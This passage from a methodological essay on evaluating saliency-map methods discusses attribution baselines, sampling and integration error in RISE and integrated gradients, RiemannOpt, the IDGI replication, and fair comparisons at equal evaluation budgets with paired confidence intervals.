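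A start image that none of the methods use avoids the most obvious matches. It doesn't guarantee a neutral test, because two kinds of masking can look different and still act alike, as gray patches and random noise did in Pac-Man. A match can also be good in one direction and poor in the other. In the table, values made with pixels from other photographs lose almost nothing when the test fills gaps with the average colour, but values made with the average colour lose 0.065 when the test uses other photographs.

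Results from 2026 suggest that the attribution baseline matters for gradient methods too. Blur integrated gradients scored highest in every insertion comparison that Martino and Tschiatschek ran. Their test started from a blurred image, as does the method's own path. When Yang and colleagues started from a black image, blur integrated gradients scored lower than ordinary integrated gradients on DenseNet201.

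Matching would produce this pattern, but the comparison spans two studies that used different classifiers, and blur integrated gradients differ from ordinary integrated gradients in the whole path, not just its starting point. Li and colleagues found that a different attribution baseline may help even without an exact match. In their tests, expected gradients, which average over many attribution baselines taken from other images, scored 0.10 to 0.12 higher on insertion than ordinary integrated gradients on all three classifiers, with scores averaged over black and blurred start images.

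To separate the effects, a tester could run one method with several attribution baselines, score every map with every start image, and arrange the results in a grid like the one for Shapley values. Integrated gradients with black, gray and blurred attribution baselines would need three maps and nine insertion tests per photograph. If the method beats its rivals only where the attribution baseline and start image are the same, its lead comes from the match. If it also leads in the other cells, the lead more likely reflects the quality of its maps.

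## Comparing methods at different sample counts

A comparison between two methods that mask pixels in the same way can still be unfair if one evaluates the model 8,000 times per map and the other only 50 times. A map made with few evaluations is an estimate of the map the method would produce with unlimited evaluations. If the estimate is poor, the map ranks some pixels in the wrong order, which usually lowers the insertion score even though the method itself may be sound.

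### Sampling error and integration error

For each pixel, RISE divides the summed outputs by the expected number of masks that leave the pixel visible, rather than the actual number. With 100 masks that hide each pixel half the time, the expected number is 50, but the actual number has a standard deviation of 5. A pixel visible in 55 masks therefore gets a value about 10% too high. With 8,000 masks, a count one standard deviation above the expected number raises the value by only about 1%. The outputs also vary from mask to mask, which adds a second error. Both errors shrink with the square root of the sample count, so halving them takes four times as many masks.

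Even moderate noise can put many unimportant pixels at the top of the ranking, because a photograph has so many of them. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image have a true value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 1,000 important pixels get an estimate above 1, but so do about 1,100 unimportant ones. More than half of the pixels that the insertion test restores first are therefore unimportant. With four times as many samples, only one or two unimportant pixels get an estimate above 1. In RISE, neighbouring pixels share the same mask cells, so whole patches move up or down the ranking together.

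Noise makes the order more random, which lowers the score of any map that beats random ordering and can raise the score of one that does worse.

Integrated gradients have a different problem. The method uses no random numbers, so two runs with the same settings give the same map, but both contain the same error from replacing an integral with a sum. The one-input model from the first section, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), has an exact integral of 0.993 between 0 and 1. A program that uses the gradient at the start of each interval gets these results:

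| Steps | Estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.740 | 75% |
| 16 | 1.157 | 16% |
| 64 | 1.033 | 4% |

Using the gradient in the middle of each interval gives 0.931 with four steps, an error of 6%. This is more accurate here than 16 steps under another rule, so a paper should state the rule as well as the number of steps. In an image, the gradients of different pixels peak at different points along the path, so their errors also differ, which can change the pixel order.

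Comparing independent runs reveals sampling error but not integration error. To detect integration error, a tester can double the number of steps and see whether the map changes.

### Choosing better integration points

Evenly spaced points waste evaluations where the gradient hardly changes. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, propose RiemannOpt, which moves the points to where they matter most. If g is the quantity to integrate for one pixel, R the sum and I the true integral, the error is approximately bounded by

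|R − I| ≲ ½ × Σ_i |g′(α_i)| × (α_(i+1) − α_i)²

An interval contributes more to the bound if it is long or if g changes quickly there. With many points, the best spacing is proportional to 1/√|g′|, so where g changes four times as fast, the points should be half as far apart.

RiemannOpt works as follows:

1. Take 200 correctly classified photographs and compute g at 128 evenly spaced points for each.
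2. Estimate |g′| from the differences between neighbouring points, averaged over all pixels and photographs.
3. Use a numerical optimiser to find the points that minimise the bound for the chosen sample count.
4. Use these points for every other photograph.

The preparation takes 25,600 gradient evaluations, less than one for each of the roughly 40,000 test photographs. For ordinary integrated gradients, g changes fastest about 10% of the way along the path, when the darkened image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. For blur integrated gradients, g changes fastest about 80% of the way along.

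Swain and Singhi tested the idea on the classifier InceptionV3 with a check based on completeness, the property that the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′). The relative error is the gap between the two, as a share of f(x) − f(x′):

| Method | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
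| Blur integrated gradients | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| With RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

Blur integrated gradients benefit most from RiemannOpt, with 16 samples giving the same error as 64 evenly spaced ones. Guided integrated gradients hardly improve, probably because their path depends on the number and position of the samples, whereas the derivation assumes a fixed path. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends adding steps until the error is below 5%. Only one of the 24 averages in the table meets that standard.

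The number of steps required also depends on the model. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients to Aurora, a neural network that forecasts weather. With 64 midpoint samples and a smoothed input as the attribution baseline, the gap was between 0.02% and 3% in all nine cases.

Attributions can also pass the completeness check and still contain errors. If one pixel's value is 0.2 too high and another's is 0.2 too low, the sum is correct but the pixels may be ranked in the wrong order. The check is useless for IDGI, which divides the change in output at each step among the pixels. These changes add up to f(x) − f(x′) with any number of steps, however inaccurate the individual pixel values are.

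Swain and Singhi also report insertion scores, which RiemannOpt improved by up to 20%. They warn that the insertion score measures how well a map works and was not designed to measure the accuracy of an integral. They use it because they expect accurate maps to generally score better than noisy ones. This is reasonable, but the insertion score and the completeness error can change by very different amounts. In a separate study by Singhi and Kumari, also on InceptionV3, going from 16 to 128 steps raised the insertion score of blur integrated gradients only from 0.096 to 0.102. In the table above, the same increase in steps cuts the completeness error from 0.886 to 0.114.

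The RiemannOpt paper plots raw and normalised insertion scores for each method and sample count, but gives neither the values nor a formula for the normalised score. It cites earlier work for the measure, including *IDGI*, which divides by t. Without the values, readers can't check from the paper whether normalisation swapped the ranks of two close methods.

### The IDGI replication at 8 to 128 steps

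Singhi and Kumari do give the values, for ten classifiers at five step counts. These are their results for InceptionV3, where IG stands for integrated gradients:

| Steps | IG, raw | IG with IDGI, raw | Blur IG with IDGI, raw | IG with IDGI, ratio | Blur IG with IDGI, ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.233 | 0.350 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.351 | 0.379 |
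| 32 | 0.129 | 0.382 | 0.341 | 0.441 | 0.396 |
| 64 | 0.133 | 0.409 | 0.360 | 0.472 | 0.416 |
| 128 | 0.135 | 0.419 | 0.379 | 0.483 | 0.437 |

The blur version of IDGI leads with 8 or 16 steps, and the ordinary version leads from 32 steps on. Ordinary IDGI loses to the blur version on all ten classifiers at 8 steps and beats it on six of the ten at 128 steps.

Ratio normalisation doesn't undo the reversal, because t depends on the model and the photograph, not on the number of steps. Ordinary IDGI's raw score with 8 steps is 47% of its raw score with 128 steps, and after division by t the figure is 48%. Subtracting b or the score of a random ordering doesn't undo the reversal either, because these values are the same for maps made with 8 and 128 steps. On InceptionV3, normalisation doesn't change the order of any methods at any of the five step counts.

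IDGI is more sensitive to the step count than the methods it builds on. It divides the change in output over each step according to the gradient at the start of that step. This works for short steps, but over a long step the gradient may have changed completely by the time the output rises. Singhi and Kumari suggest that ordinary IDGI gains more from extra steps because the output rises along much of its path, while a blurred image sharpens mostly in the last tenth of its path.

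The paper says that the gains become marginal beyond about 32 steps. That fits the InceptionV3 results, but between 64 and 128 steps the score of ordinary IDGI rose from 0.122 to 0.149 on MobileNetV2 and from 0.099 to 0.120 on ResNet50V2. At 128 steps, the blur version scores higher than ordinary IDGI on both networks, with 0.201 against 0.149 on MobileNetV2 and 0.237 against 0.120 on ResNet50V2, but more steps could narrow these leads.

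More steps don't always raise the score. For blur integrated gradients without IDGI, the score fell from 0.087 with 8 steps to 0.080 with 128 on DenseNet121, and from 0.150 to 0.140 on ResNet152V2. This may be because the accurate map ranks pixels worse than chance on these networks, so the errors from using fewer steps improve it, but the study has no random ordering to compare with.

### Why the replication's scores are lower

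The scores in the replication are well below those that Yang and colleagues reported in the original paper. On DenseNet201, the difference is much larger for the plain methods than for the versions with IDGI:

| Method on DenseNet201 | Original | Replication | Share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.329 | 0.152 | 46% |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.341 | 0.177 | 52% |
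| Blur integrated gradients | 0.283 | 0.107 | 38% |
| Integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.457 | 0.390 | 85% |
| Guided integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.397 | 0.333 | 84% |
| Blur integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.395 | 0.316 | 80% |

Step count can't explain this. The original used 200 steps and the replication 128, but going from 64 to 128 steps raised the score of integrated gradients by only 0.002. Lower confidence can't explain it either, because the ratio-normalised scores for integrated gradients are just as far apart, at 0.354 and 0.168. A different attribution baseline might have lowered the scores of ordinary and guided integrated gradients, but blur integrated gradients, whose score fell the most, don't start from a black image.

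The weights differ because the replication took its models from PyTorch instead of TensorFlow. The two papers may also have tested different networks under the name ResNet50V2, since "V2" after ResNet means a different architecture in TensorFlow's model library but a second set of weights in PyTorch's. DenseNet201 has no such ambiguity, however, and different weights alone would not obviously hurt the plain methods so much more than IDGI.

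Treating negative values differently would produce this pattern. Because IDGI uses squared gradients, nearly all its values are positive when the output rises steadily. The plain methods produce many negative values, so the rules for signs and colour channels matter much more for them. Singhi and Kumari had to rewrite the insertion test code because the original authors had not published theirs, so a mismatch is quite possible. Scoring one set of maps with both conventions would show whether this explains the pattern.

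The replication also appears internally inconsistent. Blur integrated gradients score 0.039 on VGG16 and 0.256 on VGG19, although the two networks are very similar and ordinary integrated gradients score 0.049 and 0.058 on them. The finding that IDGI makes blur integrated gradients worse on three classifiers relies on similarly high scores for the method without IDGI. The comparison of step counts is safer, because the code and weights presumably stayed the same from 8 steps to 128.

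### How many masks are enough

Sakowicz compared RISE with VRISE, the variant with irregular polygons, at several mask counts on ResNet50. The averages cover eight parameter settings and 200 photographs, of which 142 show a single object of the class:

| Masks | RISE, one object | VRISE, one object | RISE, several objects | VRISE, several objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.517 | 0.521 |
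| 250 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| 500 | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| 1,000 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| 4,000 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

VRISE scores higher than RISE at every mask count, but by at most 0.008, so RISE can score higher when it uses twice as many masks. On photographs of one object, RISE scores 0.661 with 1,000 masks, while VRISE scores 0.659 with 500. A paper could therefore report either method as better, depending on which one it gave more masks.

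The best settings also depend on the number of masks. Sakowicz observed that masks with few, large cells quickly give stable but coarse maps, while masks with more than 12 cells per side give noisy maps unless RISE uses over 10,000 masks. A setting tuned for 8,000 masks may therefore work poorly with 500.

The Sobol-based method of Fel and colleagues had a better deletion score than RISE with 3,936 evaluations, about half of the 8,000 masks that RISE normally uses on ResNet50. With only 492 evaluations, its score would have been worse than RISE's.

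Even 8,000 masks may not be enough for a stable map. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 32,768 masks per run. They treated a map as converged if the distance between the runs fell below a fixed threshold. Only 389 photographs converged with the standard settings. For a photograph of goldfish, the runs never came close to the threshold when each cell was visible half the time, but they converged when each cell was visible a tenth of the time.

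The figure of 389 depends on the threshold, which Brunke and colleagues set at the most common distance between runs, so many photographs were bound to fail to meet it. They also measured the distance between the maps' values, but the insertion score depends only on the pixel order, so two maps can differ noticeably in their values and still give nearly the same score.

Koprolin and colleagues measured the correlation between independent runs of RISE on their weather model. It rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. This is close to what pure sampling error would produce. If the variance of the error is proportional to 1/N, the correlation between two runs with N masks each is

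r = 1/(1 + c/N)

for some constant c. A correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks gives c ≈ 500, which predicts 0.67 at 1,024 masks. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.95 would take between 9,000 and 10,000 masks. Their masks had 648 cells, compared with 49 in the standard version of RISE for photographs, so photographs may need fewer.

The reported "self-correlation" rises from 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. This would be expected if each partial map were compared with the final map of the same run, because the last comparison would be between the final map and itself. A single run can therefore look fully converged even when two independent runs agree only moderately.

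### Equal evaluations, equal time or full convergence

Rescaling can't correct for sample counts, so the methods have to be run under fair conditions. The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of model evaluations, but some evaluations take more computation than others. A RISE mask needs only a forward pass through the network, while a step of integrated gradients also needs a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that estimate, 200 integration steps take about as much computation as 600 masks. Some methods can't make use of extra computation. Grad-CAM, for example, needs one forward and one backward pass, and repeating them gives the same result.

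A time limit puts all methods on one scale. Huber and colleagues tuned each method on ten game states and chose the best settings that took at most three seconds per map. They ran everything on the same graphics processor. The scores below are sums of standardised insertion results:

| Method | Best score at any speed | Time | Best score within the limit | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARFA | 7.03 | 12.1 s | 1.46 | 3.0 s |
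| Occlusion | 6.76 | 10.9 s | 2.33 | 2.8 s |
| LIME, Quickshift segments | 6.24 | 11.4 s | 4.23 | 2.8 s |
| LIME, SLIC segments | 3.99 | 3.1 s | 3.86 | 2.1 s |
| RISE | 3.21 | 5.1 s | 2.66 | 1.5 s |

The time limit moves SARFA from first place to last, if the scores are comparable between methods, which is uncertain because of the standardisation. The limit also affects detail as well as noise. Without it, occlusion used one-pixel patches, which take 7,056 evaluations on an 84 by 84 screen. To meet the limit, it had to use patches of two by two pixels, which take 1,764 evaluations but show less detail. The one-pixel version would have met the limit on a processor four times as fast. A time limit is therefore useful for someone with similar hardware, but its results may not hold on newer machines.

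Plotting the score against the number of samples avoids having to choose a single sample count. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), has the data for such a plot. The paper studies methods that divide an image into 64 regions and search for the best order in which to add them. Greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the model's output most. TRACE, the paper's own method, first looks for a good set of eight regions. It tests random sets over five rounds, favouring regions that appear in the best sets, and then uses greedy search to complete the order.

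Their accounting has clear rules:

- Every evaluation used to choose the order counts, including those in TRACE's first stage.
- If TRACE draws the same set twice, it reuses the stored result, and only the first evaluation counts.
- The insertion and deletion tests themselves don't count.
- Gradient methods have no entry.

These are the results for 100 photographs and CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match images with text:

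| Method | Evaluations per photograph | Insertion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | 4,112 | 0.839 |
| Greedy search from random regions, three runs | 3,691 to 3,742 | 0.825 to 0.827 |
| TRACE, 8 sets per round | 3,550 | 0.841 |
| TRACE, 16 sets per round | 3,625 | 0.854 |
| TRACE, 32 sets per round | 3,733 | 0.872 |
| TRACE, 64 sets per round | 3,921 | 0.873 |

Every version of TRACE scores higher than greedy search and uses fewer evaluations, so on these photographs TRACE is better at any budget in the table. Other comparisons depend on the budget. On ResNet-101, greedy search scored 0.841 with about 4,080 evaluations, while PhaseWin, a faster search, scored 0.804 with 1,750.

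Leaving the insertion test out of the sample count makes sense, because the test is run on every method. The blank entries for gradient methods are less helpful, since a reader can't plot those methods alongside the others. The count also needs a careful definition. Greedy search over 64 regions tries 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidates, about half of the reported 4,112. This would roughly fit if each candidate took two evaluations, one with the chosen regions visible and one with them hidden.

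Evaluations also leave out memory. When Gu and colleagues explained a vision-language model's answers, TRACE took 15.8 seconds and used 7.2 GB of memory per example, while LLaVA-CAM, which uses gradients, took 11.3 seconds but used 27.1 GB. Memory-saving settings reduced LLaVA-CAM's use to 16.0 GB.

The last option is to run every method until its score stops changing. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether irregular masks are better than square ones in principle, rather than with a limited number of samples. It can take a great deal of computation, and extrapolating from shorter runs is risky. From the scores for 1,000 and 4,000 masks, RISE would end up at 0.674 on photographs of one object if the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and at 0.680 if it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. VRISE scores 0.678 with 4,000 masks, so the assumed rate determines whether RISE would end up above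 or below that score.

To check whether a mask-based method has converged, a tester can split 8,000 masks in half and make a separate map from each half, without evaluating the model on any more masks. If the two maps have clearly different insertion scores, 8,000 masks are not enough for that photograph. For integrated gradients, the tester can double the number of steps and compare the two scores.

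### Uncertainty from the test images

A method's average score depends on which photographs are used. If the scores have standard deviation s over n independent photographs, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. Insertion scores vary widely between photographs, largely because t varies, so the intervals for single methods are wide and often overlap.

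Methods tested on the same photographs share most of this variation. Here are scores for two methods on four photographs:

| Photograph | A | B | A − B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.035 |

Treating the two columns as separate samples gives the difference of 0.035 a standard error of 0.23, so it looks meaningless. Using the last column gives a standard error of 0.0065, because A leads by a similar amount every time. With only four photographs the 95% interval is wider than two standard errors, but it still runs from about 0.014 to 0.056 and excludes zero. In general, the variance of the paired differences is

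s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. Papers that publish only a mean and standard deviation for each method leave out ρ, so readers can't calculate the paired interval themselves.

Random methods add a second source of variation, because a different set of masks would give a different map. In Sakowicz's experiment, the standard deviation between runs of RISE on photographs of one object was 0.052 with 100 masks and 0.017 with 4,000. In Gu and colleagues' results, the averages from three random starting points for greedy search differed by up to 0.002. TRACE's gain from doubling the sets per round from 32 to 64 is also about 0.002, so it could easily be due to chance.

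Testing more photographs reduces both kinds of random variation, but it doesn't make up for the score a method loses by using too few samples. RISE with 100 masks would still average around 0.62 on a million single-object photographs. The interval would be very narrow, but it would apply only to RISE with 100 masks.

The standard error is also valid only if the images are independent. Huber and colleagues used 1,000 states from one stream of play per game. In Pac-Man with a noise start image, RISE had a mean of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and random maps had a mean of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the states were independent, the standard error of the difference without pairing would be 0.08, and RISE's lead of 0.25 would be about three times as large. But neighbouring frames of a game look almost the same. If 20 of them carry as much information as one independent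 state, the standard error is 0.35, and the lead could be chance. Calculating paired differences and resampling whole stretches of play, instead of single frames, would give a more accurate interval.
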